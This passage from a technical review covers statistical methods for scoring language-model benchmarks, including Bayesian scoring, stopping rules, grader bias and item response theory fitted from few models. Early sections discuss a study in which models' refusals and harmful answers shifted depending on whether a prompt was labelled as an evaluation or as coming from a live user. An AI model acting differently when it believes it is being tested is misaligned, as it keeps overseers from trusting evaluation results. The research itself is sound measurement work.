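The methods give results in the same direction but with different degrees of certainty. Burnat and Davidson warn that the Bayesian intervals are narrower partly because their approximation to the posterior underestimates the tails in small samples. They left full sampling for later work. They also caution that 20 items only weakly identify the spread between items, so they chose the regression over a random-intercept fit as their planned main analysis.

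We would expect the Bayesian estimates to be larger, because a random-intercept model estimates the effect on a single item, while the regression estimates the effect on the average over items. Averaging over items of different difficulty flattens the logistic curve. A spread in item difficulty of about 1.5 logits would be enough to explain the gap between 0.67 and 0.48.

The narrow intervals probably have another cause besides the approximation. A random intercept lets items differ in how often models refuse them, but not in how much the evaluation label changes refusals. If the label has a large effect on some requests and none on others, repeated answers to one request are not independent evidence about the label's average effect. Even with better sampling, the statistical model would need a label effect that varies by item, and 20 items might not be enough to estimate how much it varies.

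### Scoring repeated answers without sampling

For a simple success rate, an evaluator can avoid both sampling and approximation. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, give each item's success rate an independent uniform prior, which is Beta(1,1). After K trials, the posterior mean for an item is

q = (successes + 1) / (K + 2)

The benchmark score is the average of q over the n items, and its standard error is

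√(Σ q(1 − q) / (K + 3)) / n

This standard error covers chance on the existing items only. The same approach works for graded answers, with a separate count for each grade.

When every item has the same number of trials, this score ranks models exactly as average accuracy does. Hariri and colleagues compared it with Pass@k, the estimated chance of at least one success in k attempts, on four mathematics competitions with 80 trials per problem. On one competition, the score's ranking of 11 models settled after 27 trials on average, compared with 48.5 for the best Pass@k measure. On another, the score's ranking often failed to settle within 80 trials. In a simulation with 30 problems, it took about 199 trials per problem to distinguish, at 95% confidence, two models with success rates of 60.8% and 62.1%.

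The Bayesian score can mislead when K is small. Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 items in both of two trials and the other 10 once each. Its accuracy is 95%, but its Bayesian score is only 0.725, with a 95% interval of 0.69 to 0.76. A uniform prior favors no particular success rate on a single item, but 100 independent ones amount to a confident prediction that the benchmark average lies between 44% and 56%. Hariri and colleagues provide a conversion back to average accuracy, which restores the 95%. A hierarchical prior also avoids the problem, because it uses the other items' results to estimate how common high success rates are.

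Hariri and colleagues also simulated priors based on results from an earlier version of the model being tested. A few old results improved the ranking when there were few new trials. Sixteen old trials per item eventually produced a worse ranking than a uniform prior, because they outweighed real changes between the versions.

### Choosing the next trial and when to stop

Posteriors that update after every answer can also guide which item to test next. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimate how many items a model solves more than, say, 90% of the time. Each item has its own Beta posterior, without partial pooling. An item with a 50% posterior chance of being above the threshold contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the variance of the count, while an item with a 99% chance contributes about 0.01. The method next tests the item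 where one more answer should reduce this variance most.

On two agentic benchmarks, this method took 43% to 44% fewer trials than cycling through the items equally. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, it took no fewer trials at a threshold of 95%. The model refused most requests almost every time, so nearly all of them needed many trials to confirm a rate that high. At thresholds of 80% or below, the method took 54% to 84% fewer trials.

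Pilditch's software, optstop, determines when to stop an evaluation rather than which item to try next. By default, it stops when the 97% interval for the success rate is narrower than a chosen width, such as five percentage points. It can also stop when further trials barely narrow the interval. If a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, to avoid stopping before a rare and possibly dangerous success appears.

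In the nine evaluations, each with about 200 items and ten planned trials per item, optstop removed 57% to 97% of the trials. For right-or-wrong scores the range was 59% to 84%. Scores from the shortened runs differed from the full-run scores by 0.006 on average and 0.022 at most. These reductions depend on planning many trials per item, and an evaluator who can run only two per item has fewer to cut.

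In Bayesian statistics, the posterior depends on the data and the prior but not on why the evaluator stopped testing. This does not guarantee that 94% intervals contain the true value 94% of the time. In Pilditch's simulations of right-or-wrong scores with moderate differences between items, they did so only about 80% of the time. Pilditch attributes this to small samples and stresses that the software controls an interval's width, not its coverage. Anyone using such a stopping rule for a safety threshold should simulate its coverage first.

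### Adding the grader

When a person or another language model marks the answers, the grader's habits become part of the data. The AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* recommends estimating them in the same Bayesian regression as the models' performance. In the notation used here, the chance that grader r marks an answer correct becomes

logit(P) = θ − b + δ + g(r)

A lenient grader has a positive g. If g = 0.5, an answer with a 50% chance of passing under a neutral grader has a 62% chance of passing. If one grader marks every answer, the analyst can't separate g from the models' abilities. Measuring leniency requires at least two graders to mark some of the same answers, and the analyst must choose a reference, such as setting g to zero for human graders.

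A grader changes the order of the models if it favours those from its own family, but not if it is equally lenient towards all of them. Representing this preference requires a separate term for each pairing of grader and model family. Human grades are most useful here because two automatic graders may share the same preference.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, apply item response theory to the grader. In their model, each answer has an unknown quality, and each version of the grading prompt has its own discrimination and thresholds for awarding each score. They alter the prompt slightly, with typing errors, line breaks or synonyms, and check whether the measurements stay stable. They compare a grader with people only after it passes this test. The comparison is still needed because a grader can be consistently wrong.

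A leniency term may not be enough when graders measure different things, as they did in Burnat and Davidson's study, because it can only represent a constant shift. The main grader checked whether an answer provided the requested harmful help, while the second, Llama Guard, often marked refusals as unsafe because they mentioned the harmful topic. On one Llama model's answers, the two agreed less often than expected by chance. With both graders, the tuned OLMo-3 model gave fewer harmful answers under the evaluation label than under the live-user label, but most of the differences between model families were no longer statistically significant with Llama Guard.

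### The frequentist reply

Much of the argument for using Bayesian methods on small evaluations is that the normal approximation, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable there. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova argued in 2025 that evaluators should not rely on it with fewer than a few hundred data points. According to Hariri and colleagues' summary of that work, the approximation often understates uncertainty and can produce impossible intervals, while Bayesian intervals with uniform priors have better coverage.

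When a model solves ten items out of ten, the estimated standard error is zero, so the normal interval runs from 100% to 100%. A Bayesian interval with a uniform prior runs from 72% to 99.8%. The Wilson interval, a frequentist method from 1927, runs from 72% to 100%, so replacing the normal approximation doesn't require a prior.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) develops this reply in a software package called evalstats. The paper compares many methods on evaluations with fewer than 100 items, judging each by how often its intervals contain the true value in simulations. For paired right-or-wrong results, a frequentist interval by Bonett and Price had better worst-case coverage and controlled false alarms better than the Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues. Bootstrap intervals, which analysts compute by resampling the data, were too narrow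 in nearly every setting. Evalstats still uses a Bayesian-derived interval for some ratings because it performed well.

Luettgau and colleagues consider a correction for multiple comparisons unnecessary because one fit estimates all the effects together. Partial pooling pulls extreme estimates toward the average, but by the right amount only if the spread of the effects is well estimated. evalstats widens the intervals instead. In a test with eight prompts and 20 items, at least one of its 28 pairwise intervals missed the true difference only 0.6% of the time, but the intervals were so wide that it almost never found a difference.

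For biased graders, Arawjo replaces the term g with a correction from a random sample of human grades. Suppose an automatic grader passes 70% of 1,000 answers. On 50 randomly chosen answers, it passes 72% and people pass 64%, so the basic correction lowers the overall score by eight points to 62%. Unlike the regression, the correction doesn't require the analyst to specify the form of the bias, but it fails if the sample isn't random. Arawjo recommends it even when automatic graders and people agree closely. In simulations with rating scales, false alarms from uncorrected scores were most common when a standard measure of agreement was between 0.8 and 0.9.

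Arawjo mainly tests intervals for averages and differences between averages from a single run. evalstats can also analyse repeated runs, but Arawjo leaves validation of the resulting intervals to future work. The package doesn't estimate a separate δ for each model and item, so its good coverage for averages doesn't show how best to estimate individual effects from two or three trials.

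## Estimating item properties from a small number of models

An item-response fit can estimate a language model's ability from thousands of items, but it can estimate an item's difficulty and discrimination only from the models that attempted that item, sometimes only a dozen. Tests for people usually have thousands of test-takers and far fewer items. Running every model ten times produces more data, but the number of models stays the same.

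### Why repeated trials do not replace models

If success rates followed the two-parameter formula exactly, with no model-by-item effects, unlimited trials of two models with known, different abilities would be enough to determine an item's a and b. The trials would give each model's success rate on the item, and the two rates determine the two unknowns.

With model-by-item effects, the log-odds of success become a(θ − b) + δ, where δ is the same in every trial of a given model on a given item. If a model has memorised an item, a hundred trials will show that this model solves it, but not that the item is easy, because the effects average out only over different models.

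The table gives the approximate standard error, in logits, of one item's difficulty. These values apply when δ has a standard deviation of 1, we know the models' abilities, and those abilities are close to the item's difficulty.

| Models | Trials per model | Standard error of difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 6 | Unlimited | 0.4 |
| 60 | 1 | 0.3 |

Sixty models with one trial each give a better estimate than six models with unlimited trials.

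Discrimination is harder to estimate because it is the slope that describes how quickly the log-odds of success rise with model ability, so the evidence comes from comparing models of different ability. With six models at θ = −1.5, −0.9, −0.3, 0.3, 0.9 and 1.5, and a standard deviation of 1 for δ, the estimated slope would have a standard error of 0.40 even if unlimited trials gave us all six success rates exactly. An item with a true discrimination of 1 could easily be estimated anywhere between 0.2 and 1.8. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the probabilities that a model assigns to its answers alongside right-or-wrong results, but these probabilities have the same limitation when they come from the same few models.

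### Two items without finite estimates

With one trial per cell, some estimates don't exist. Suppose the three strongest of those six models solve one item and the three weakest fail it, and all six solve a second item. The table shows how probable each item's six answers are under different parameter values, treating the abilities as known.

| Dividing item, b = 0 | Probability of its answers | Item that all six solve, a = 1 | Probability of its answers |
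|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1 | 0.11 | b = −2 | 0.33 |
| a = 5 | 0.65 | b = −4 | 0.84 |
| a = 20 | 0.995 | b = −8 | 0.997 |

A steeper curve always fits the dividing item better, so its slope *a* has no finite maximum-likelihood estimate, and the software stops only when it reaches a numerical limit. The answers don't determine the item's difficulty either, because a vertical step anywhere between −0.3 and 0.3 fits all six perfectly.

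An item can get an infinite discrimination estimate without being unusually good. An ordinary item with a = 1 and b = 0 divides these six models perfectly 34% of the time. With twelve models, two at each ability, such an item still gets an infinite estimate about 8% of the time. At that rate, a benchmark with thousands of such items would have hundreds with infinite estimates.

The item that every model solves has the same problem as item 1 in the first invented table, since a lower b always fits better. In the two-parameter version, its discrimination is also undetermined. Further trials don't help if the models keep passing, because estimating these parameters requires a model weak enough to fail. But adding a few very weak models to a strong group can leave no models of intermediate ability, in which case many items will divide the two groups perfectly and their estimated discriminations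 will grow without limit.

Repeats help with some dividing items. If the third- and fourth-strongest models each solve the item in some trials and fail it in others, the curve cannot be a vertical step, because a step can produce mixed results at only one ability. Mixed results from the fourth-strongest model alone would not rule out a step, since the step could be exactly at that model's ability. Models often pass or fail every trial of an item, and in that case the estimate still diverges.

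A prior makes both estimates finite, much as partial pooling does for success rates, but with six models it strongly influences the result. For example, if b is fixed at 0 and the logarithm of the discrimination, a, has a normal prior centred on 0, the most probable discrimination for the dividing item is about 1.4 when the prior's standard deviation is 0.5 and about 2.8 when it is 1.

### Related models count for less

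A response matrix can have more rows than independent test-takers. Of the 192 models in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, 36 came from Alibaba, and some were dated versions of the same product. The answers from two entries matched each other more closely than either set matched that entry's own earlier answers, so the two were probably the same model under different names.

Suppose 30 models come from ten families, with three models in each. If family members' answers to an item still correlate at 0.5 after accounting for ability and difficulty, the 30 models provide as much information about the item as 30 / (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 15 unrelated ones. A fit that assumes independence will underestimate the standard error of the item's difficulty by a factor of √2, or about 1.4.

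Bulut splits ability into model and scaffold terms, which partly accounts for relatedness among coding agents. These terms represent shared overall strength but not a shared δ, such as when every agent built on the same model fails to fix a particular bug. An analysis of several runs can therefore still count one quirk several times.

### Simulations with known answers

Nobody knows the true discrimination of a real benchmark item, so researchers test estimation methods on simulated data. They choose abilities and item properties, use an item-response model to generate right and wrong answers, fit the model to those answers, and compare the estimates with the values they chose.

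The largest such study for AI benchmarks is *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, which Jiang and colleagues published in July 2026. They took item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks and simulated response matrices under three common item-response models. Across 18,000 conditions, they compared marginal maximum likelihood, sampling from the posterior, variational inference (which replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution), and a neural network.

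They found that the classical methods could become computationally infeasible on large benchmarks. The methods that scaled better could give unreliable item estimates and rankings when there were few models or when abilities did not follow a bell curve. Abilities on a real leaderboard may well be clustered, with many similar models near the top and a few old ones far below.

According to Bulut, Jiang and colleagues found that item parameters were poorly recovered with 30 test-takers. They recommend that analysts simulate data from their own fitted item-response model. An analyst treats the estimates as true, generates a new response matrix with the same number of AI models and items, refits it and compares the new estimates with the original ones. This check is useful because it matches the benchmark's actual size and difficulty. It can't reveal problems caused by features the formula leaves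 out, such as related AI models or a second ability, unless the analyst adds them to the simulation.

Bulut followed this advice with 160 simulated leaderboards, each with 27 or 54 runs and 200 or 500 tasks. Estimated difficulties correlated at .96 with the true ones. These results look better than the poor ones for 30 test-takers partly because Bulut's fit had no discriminations to estimate. The difficulties also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.5 logits, so even a correlation of .96 leaves a typical error of about 0.4 logits. Quantities that depended on only a few units were estimated less accurately. There were six scaffolds, and when particular pairings of model and scaffold mattered a lot, estimated scaffold effects correlated with the true ones at only .57 to .81. Running more of the possible pairings improved predictions for untried pairings, but adding tasks helped little.

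Fitting can fail even with many models. Qu and colleagues fitted the two-parameter version to the results of 2,211 models on six benchmarks, and the standard program, mirt, failed to converge on the four with the most items. They attribute such failures to items on which nearly all models score the same and to other patterns that make the calculation unstable. Their faster method fitted all six, but a calculation can converge even when there are too few models for reliable estimates.

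### A case for twelve models

*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* makes the best case for working with few models. For 21 of its 25 benchmarks, the researchers used 12 models, ranging from 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters. They picked one at random from each of ten bands of a public leaderboard and added one from each end. Each model attempted every item 4 to 32 times. The researchers estimated only ability and difficulty, with priors on both and an allowance for guessing on multiple-choice items.

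To check the estimates, the researchers removed one AI model at a time and refitted the item-response model. On every benchmark, the new difficulty estimates had an average correlation of at least 0.97 with the original ones. They conclude that 12 AI models are enough to estimate difficulty stably.

This test is easy to pass because each refit shares 11 of its 12 models with the original. Even if the models' results were uncorrelated across items, a total over 12 models would correlate with a total over 11 of them at √(11/12), or 0.96. The averages of 0.97 to 0.98 on three sets of logic puzzles are hardly better than that. The average of 0.995 on MATH-500 is evidence of agreement between models. If difficulty were a simple total, this figure would require any two models' results to correlate at about 0.4 across items. Comparing difficulties estimated from two separate groups of six models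 would be a harder test, and more relevant to anyone who wants to use the difficulties with new models.

The researchers also tried adding discriminations. On 21 of the 25 benchmarks, the version without them scored better on the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises extra parameters. This supports leaving them out for data of this size, but it doesn't show that the items discriminate equally. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, with about 170 models, BIC also favoured equal discriminations on seven of eight benchmarks, while a likelihood-ratio test rejected them on all eight. The paper attributes the BIC results to the heavy penalty on hundreds of extra parameters.

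### Whether high discriminations last

The safety researchers tested their discrimination estimates by splitting the models into two random halves and fitting each half separately. They took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half and looked up the same items in the second. In fits without priors, these items kept only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench, averaged over ten random splits.

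We should expect a drop like this when an analyst selects the highest of many noisy estimates. Some of the selected items really do separate models well, but others rank high because the models in the first half happened to divide neatly on them, and that chance result doesn't carry over to different models.

The researchers then added a prior on each item's discrimination and another on its intercept, the log-odds of success for a model with θ = 0. The top 25 items now kept 68% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 76% on HarmBench.

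Part of this improvement is automatic, because a prior lowers the most extreme estimates in the first half and so leaves them less room to fall in the second. A prior that forced every discrimination to 1 would give a retention of 100%, but the estimates would be useless for choosing items. The researchers report that their priors left most discriminations unchanged, which suggests that the priors mainly removed absurd values. Even with the priors, the top items lost about a quarter to a third of their estimated discrimination when the models changed, and each half contained many more models than most evaluators have.

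On several of the benchmarks, the four-parameter version fitted the data less well than the three-parameter version. The four-parameter version becomes the three-parameter version when its ceiling is set to 1, so its best possible fit cannot be worse. The search had therefore failed to find the best solution, with up to about 5,000 parameters to estimate from only about 170 models.

### Four parameters from twelve models

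Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, fitted the four-parameter version to far fewer models. Their system, PSN-IRT, uses one neural network to estimate a language model's ability θ from the model's identity, and another to estimate a, b, c and d from an item's identity. The four-parameter formula combines these numbers into a probability of a correct answer, and training adjusts both networks so that the probabilities match the recorded answers as closely as possible.

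The researchers applied PSN-IRT to 12 language models and 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks. Eight of the models were strong, and they added four weaker ones so that easy items would not look useless. PSN-IRT therefore estimates four properties of each item from 12 right-or-wrong answers.

Twelve such answers can form only 2¹² = 4,096 patterns, so many of the more than 41,000 items must have the same pattern as another item. The networks don't receive the items' text, so they have no information that would justify giving items with the same pattern different difficulties or discriminations. If PSN-IRT gives them different values, the difference comes from the training procedure.

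PSN-IRT still predicted 80% of held-out answers correctly, compared with 71% to 72% for four conventional ways of fitting the same formula. It also ranked the 12 models in the same order from two separate parts of the test data. Three of the conventional methods had a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.97 on this check, meaning that only one of the 66 pairs of models changed order.

Zhou and colleagues checked the item estimates by retraining PSN-IRT on random subsets of the items. The new parameters correlated with the original ones at 0.74 to 0.95. All of these fits used the same 12 models, so the check shows only how the estimates change when the items change. The split-half check on the safety benchmarks varied the models, which are in short supply.

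### Two of 66 pairs

PSN-IRT gives a single best value for each parameter, with no measure of uncertainty. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) added approximate posteriors. The method keeps the trained networks and places a bell curve around the weights of their final layers. The curve is wider when the fit worsens more slowly as those weights change. The analysis used the same 12 models and 29,309 of the items, and it separated only 2 of the 66 pairs of models with more than 95% probability.

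The analysis treated ability and difficulty as uncertain but held discrimination fixed at its estimated value. Mandujano Reyes first let both difficulty and discrimination vary and compared the predicted probabilities with actual success rates on 5,000 held-out answers. They differed by 0.18 to 0.26 on average, and ten times as much fitting data didn't reduce the gap. Fixing discrimination reduced it to about 0.08.

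Discrimination multiplies the gap between ability and difficulty in a(θ − b), so uncertainty about a widens the range of possible log-odds of success. Suppose θ − b could be anywhere from 1 to 3. With a fixed at 1, the log-odds also run from 1 to 3. If a could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5, they run from 0.5 to 4.5. A bell curve around the final layer describes this combined uncertainty badly and makes it too wide, which pulls predictions towards 50%. Fixing a prevents this, but it treats discrimination as exactly known when it is the item property that is hardest to estimate from twelve models.

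The figure of 2 in 66 probably understates how many pairs of models can be told apart. With 20,000 answers each, an ordinary comparison can detect a gap of about one percentage point between two models with accuracies near 70%, and this group ranges from Vicuna-7B to DeepSeek-V3. Two parts of the data also gave identical rankings, which would be very unlikely if the order of most pairs were close to random. The calibration check doesn't resolve this, because it tests predictions of single answers, which can be accurate even when the intervals for ability are too wide. The result may be due more to the approximation than to any real similarity between the models.

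### Fisher information

One practical test of item estimates is whether they can identify a small set of items that does the work of a whole benchmark. The usual criterion is Fisher information, which measures how much an item's answer narrows down a model's ability. For the two-parameter version it is

I(θ) = a²P(1 − P)

An item gives the most information about θ when its answer is hardest to predict, which is when P is one half and P(1 − P) is largest. This happens at θ = b, where the information equals a²/4. The information from separate items adds up, and the standard error of θ is approximately 1/√(total information). Sixteen items with a = 1 and b = θ give a total of 4 and a standard error of about 0.5, as do four items with a = 2 and b = θ.

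| Distance between θ and b | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

A steep item is very informative about models whose ability is near its difficulty and almost uninformative about models far from it, so adaptive tests choose items to suit each model.

Information depends on the square of discrimination (a²), so errors in discrimination have a large effect on it. If an item's true discrimination is 1 and the estimate is 3, its calculated information can be up to nine times the true value. Selecting items for high information therefore favors those whose discrimination is overestimated. If the top safety items kept 28% of their discrimination, they would keep only about 8% of their peak information. If they kept 68%, they would keep about 46%.

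Extreme estimates also make many items appear uninformative. In the PSN-IRT fit, Mandujano Reyes found that 88% of items gave almost no information about a model as able as the strongest one, and 70% gave almost none about a model as weak as the weakest. Averaging the information over the uncertainty in each item's difficulty reduced these shares to 6.5% and 9.3%.

### When selected items beat random ones

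Whether selected items beat random ones depends partly on what they are meant to reproduce. Zhou and colleagues used a ranking based on human preferences from Chatbot Arena and OpenCompass Arena, two public leaderboards where people judge models' answers. Among the strong models, 1,000 items with high Fisher information gave a rank correlation of 0.90 with this ranking, while 1,000 random items and the full set both gave 0.24.

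These correlations imply seven models and therefore 21 pairs. The selected items put 20 of those pairs in the reference order, while the random items put 13. When the comparison included weaker models, the correlations imply 45 pairs, of which the selected items ordered 38 correctly and the random items 37. The benefit was therefore large for the strong models and negligible for the mixed group. The items were selected using these same models' answers, so the result doesn't show that they would rank a new model correctly. Choosing items by discrimination alone worked badly, because those items separated the strong group from the weak one but gave all the strong models the same score.

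Mandujano Reyes used the same data but could not reconstruct the human-preference ranking, because several of the models were no longer on the leaderboards, so the reference was the ability ranking from the full set of items. Selected items did not reliably beat random ones at any subset size from 50 to 1,000. With 1,000 items and re-estimated abilities, the rank correlation with the reference was 0.66 for selection by ordinary Fisher information, 0.91 for selection by averaged information and 0.99 for random items. This reference favours random selection in a way that human preferences do not, since a large random sample has the same mix of items as the full set.

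*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* also aimed to reproduce full-benchmark results, but for models that were not used to choose the items. The researchers fitted the two-parameter version to three-quarters of the models and tested the selected items on the rest, repeating this over 20 random splits. On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, ten adaptively chosen items predicted the full score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items. With 25 items, the reduction in error was 4% to 21%. With 50 items, random selection was as good or better on five of the eight benchmarks. Random splits can put closely related models in both groups, which may have made the selected items look slightly better than they would for a model unrelated to those used for fitting.

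Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) removed that advantage in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* by estimating difficulties and discriminations from 102 models, leaving out the six they planned to test and any related ones. They then tested between 61 and 94 versions of each of the six, saved at different points in training. Their method, Fluid Benchmarking, is an adaptive test like ATLAS, but it always picks the most informative item instead of choosing at random from the top five.

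Their reference was a model's accuracy rank on a second benchmark that tests a similar skill. They paired ARC Challenge with MMLU, and HellaSwag with WinoGrande. The table gives the average distance between the predicted rank and the reference rank, so lower is better.

| Items used | Random items, accuracy | Random items, ability | Fluid Benchmarking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
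| 50 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |

In the middle column, scoring by ability instead of accuracy reduced the distance by 5.9 places with ten items, and choosing the items adaptively reduced it by another 4.0. With 500 items, the reductions were 0.7 and 0.1. Adaptive selection therefore barely improved the ranking on the longer test, although it still made scores much steadier from one saved version to the next.

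The adaptive test also contained fewer mislabelled questions, averaging 0.01 compared with 0.75 in a random test of 100 MMLU questions. Questions with wrong answer keys tend to have low discrimination, so a selection rule based on a² seldom picks them.

Selecting items by their estimated parameters helped most when the test was short and the estimates came from a hundred or more models and were constrained by priors. The human-preference result is an exception, with a large gain from only 12 models, and it needs repeating on models that were not used to fit the item parameters. An evaluator who can run several hundred items loses little by choosing them at random and avoids errors in estimating item parameters.

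Even a fit to 102 models can't rank the items that none of them solved. Hofmann and colleagues point out that it gives all such items the same maximum difficulty. A new model stronger than all 102 will quickly reach these items, but the fit doesn't distinguish those slightly beyond the old models from those far beyond them. Only answers from stronger models can separate them, so Hofmann and colleagues recommend updating the fit regularly as new models appear.

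## Adding outside information about items and answers

The response matrix can't show which of two items is harder if every language model fails both, but other information might. A skilled person may need ten minutes for one and ten hours for the other, or the models may have given the correct option a 30% probability on one and 1% on the other. Evaluators can supplement a small matrix with such information, but each kind depends on its own assumption.

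### Probabilities instead of right and wrong

When a language model answers a multiple-choice item with a single letter, it assigns a probability to every letter before picking one. Two models that give the correct letter 45% and 2% might both choose wrongly and get a 0 in the matrix, though the first came much closer. If the probabilities of the options are rescaled to sum to 1, the probability of the correct option, q, equals the success rate p that the model would reach over infinitely many trials with ordinary sampling.

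Many models reveal only their answers, however. In *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, published in November 2026, Masayuki Takayama and Shohei Shimizu fit both kinds of data together. Both follow the two-parameter curve, P = σ(a(θ − b)). For each model and item, let Y be the sum of all the marks and probabilities, and W their number. The fit maximizes the sum, over all cells, of

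Y log P + (W − Y) log(1 − P)

With only right-or-wrong answers, this is the ordinary log-likelihood. A cell with one success, one failure and a probability of 0.8 has Y = 1 + 0 + 0.8 = 1.8 and W = 3, so it pulls P towards 1.8/3 = 0.6.

The formula isn't a true likelihood for probabilities, since a single trial can only result in 0 or 1, not 0.8. It can still give sound estimates if right-or-wrong scores and probabilities have the same mean, P, at a given ability and item. That assumption can fail badly at temperature 0, where a model that assigns the correct letter a probability of 55% on every item answers every item correctly.

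### When more data make estimates worse

Takayama and Shimizu tested the method on simulated data in which the equal-mean assumption holds. In one set of simulations, between 25 and 1,000 models answered 100 items, with five repeats of each response. With 100 or more models, the uncertainty of the item estimates fell in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of models. This uncertainty was smallest with probabilities alone and largest with right-or-wrong answers alone. Starting from 100 models with right-or-wrong answers, adding 50 models with probabilities reduced the error in the item estimates slightly more than adding 100 models with right-or-wrong answers.

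Adding models with right-or-wrong answers to 100 models with probabilities at first made the item estimates worse. The method gives every response the same weight, however noisy it is. If each probability has a variance of 1 and each right-or-wrong answer a variance of 5, the mean of 100 probabilities has a variance of 0.010. Adding 100 right-or-wrong answers raises it to (100 + 500)/200² = 0.015, and it takes 300 of them to bring it back to 0.010. Weighting each response by the inverse of its variance would avoid the problem, and Takayama and Shimizu suggest exploring such weights in future work.

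These simulations probably overstate the advantage of probabilities, because they contain no model-by-item effects (δ). On an evenly matched item, the simulated right-or-wrong answers had about twenty times the variance of the probabilities. If δ had a standard deviation of 1 logit, the ratio for five repeats would fall to about two, because using probabilities removes the chance variation but not the variation from δ.

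### One scale for two leaderboards

Takayama and Shimizu then combined two public sets of MMLU results. The Open LLM Leaderboard had probabilities for 6,465 model entries, Stanford's HELM project had right-or-wrong answers for 57, and another 22 entries appeared in both. This puts models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, which have no probabilities in the data, on the same scale as thousands of open models.

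For the 22 models in both sources, HELM's answers tended to give higher abilities than the leaderboard's probabilities did. HELM ran the models at temperature 0, so a model got full credit even if it gave the correct option only a slightly higher probability than the others. When Takayama and Shimizu scored only the most probable option in the leaderboard data, average accuracy came much closer to HELM's. The remaining differences varied in size and direction between models and subjects, and different prompts or model versions may have contributed.

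The 57 models with only HELM results probably have the same advantage, so their lead over open models may be partly due to scoring. An analyst could add a term for the source and estimate it from the shared models, much as γ represents the overall effect of a language, but one term would correct only the average shift. Converting all the probabilities to marks first would be simpler but would lose the extra information.

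Combining the sources also made the abilities of the 22 shared models less certain. With the item parameters held fixed, the typical standard error was 0.13 from probabilities alone, 0.50 from HELM's answers alone and 0.18 from both. For these well-documented models, HELM's answers added noise and a shift.

Discrimination was lowest in mathematics. In high school mathematics, 121 of 270 items had an estimated discrimination of zero. The fit doesn't allow negative values, so an item that stronger models fail more often also gets an estimate of zero, which could conceal a wrong answer key. The format may explain many of the other zeros, because a model that must name a letter immediately can't work out the answer first, so even a strong model may be close to guessing.

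Letting the model reason first removes that handicap, but the probability it then gives the correct answer is no longer a usable estimate of its success rate, because it has usually settled on an answer by the end of its reasoning. Suppose a model reaches the correct option in half of its attempts and a wrong one in the other half, each time with 99% confidence. The probability of the correct letter is then 0.99 or 0.01, depending on the attempt, while the success rate is 50%. Estimating that rate requires averaging over repeated trials, each with newly generated reasoning.

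### Predicting difficulty from the text

An evaluator who adds new items to a benchmark has no responses to them yet. Traditional calibration of a high-stakes test often needs hundreds of responses per item, according to *Learning Item Embeddings and Hyperparameters for IRT Calibration via Monte Carlo EM* (2026). The paper trains a neural network on test-takers' answers to predict an item's parameters from its content.

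*Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) applies a simpler version to AI benchmarks. It turns each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and predicts difficulty as a weighted sum of those numbers. It fits one set of weights across all the datasets, adding a short description of the dataset to each question, and also fits a separate set for each dataset. The method closely matched traditional calibration on measures of fit and ability estimation, on both the fitting data and held-out data.

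Ability estimates can be good even when the predicted difficulties of single items are inaccurate. If each predicted difficulty is off by about 1 logit, independently, the average over 100 items is off by only about 0.1 logits. But errors shared across items don't average out. If the weights make a whole new benchmark look 1 logit too easy, every ability estimated from it will be 1 logit too low.

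Combining an item's text with models' answers gives a more precise estimate of its difficulty than using either alone. In an earlier example, six models with one trial each gave an item's difficulty with a standard error of about 1 logit. If those answers alone suggest a difficulty of 2, and the text predicts 1, also with a typical error of 1 logit, the combined estimate is 1.5 with a standard error of 0.7, the same improvement in precision as adding six more models.

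Embeddings may capture an item's topic but not what it measures. *When Can Text Embeddings Replace Item Calibration?* (2026) tested them in adaptive personality tests for people. The embeddings for different traits pointed in nearly the same direction, which inflated the reported uncertainty, so an adaptive test that stops at a chosen standard error would run too long. Analysts can check for this overlap before anyone takes the test.

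### Rating what an item demands

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) replace the embedding with ratings that people can read. They wrote 18 rubrics, each with levels from 0 to 5 and above. Eleven cover cognitive demands such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual an item is and how much work it involves. For example, an item made up of ten easy additions is harder to get right than a single addition, but it requires no more skill at arithmetic. A separate rating records how hard the answer is to guess.

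A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 63 tasks, and its ratings agreed well with people's. For example, an item about Sally looking for a marble that someone moved while she was away might get level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

Zhou and colleagues then tested 15 language models and plotted each one's success against the level of each demand. The resulting abilities don't depend on which other models took the test, so adding ten strong models doesn't change any older score. They can also be compared directly with an item's demands. A model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 should fail an item with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is 2 and the item demands 4.

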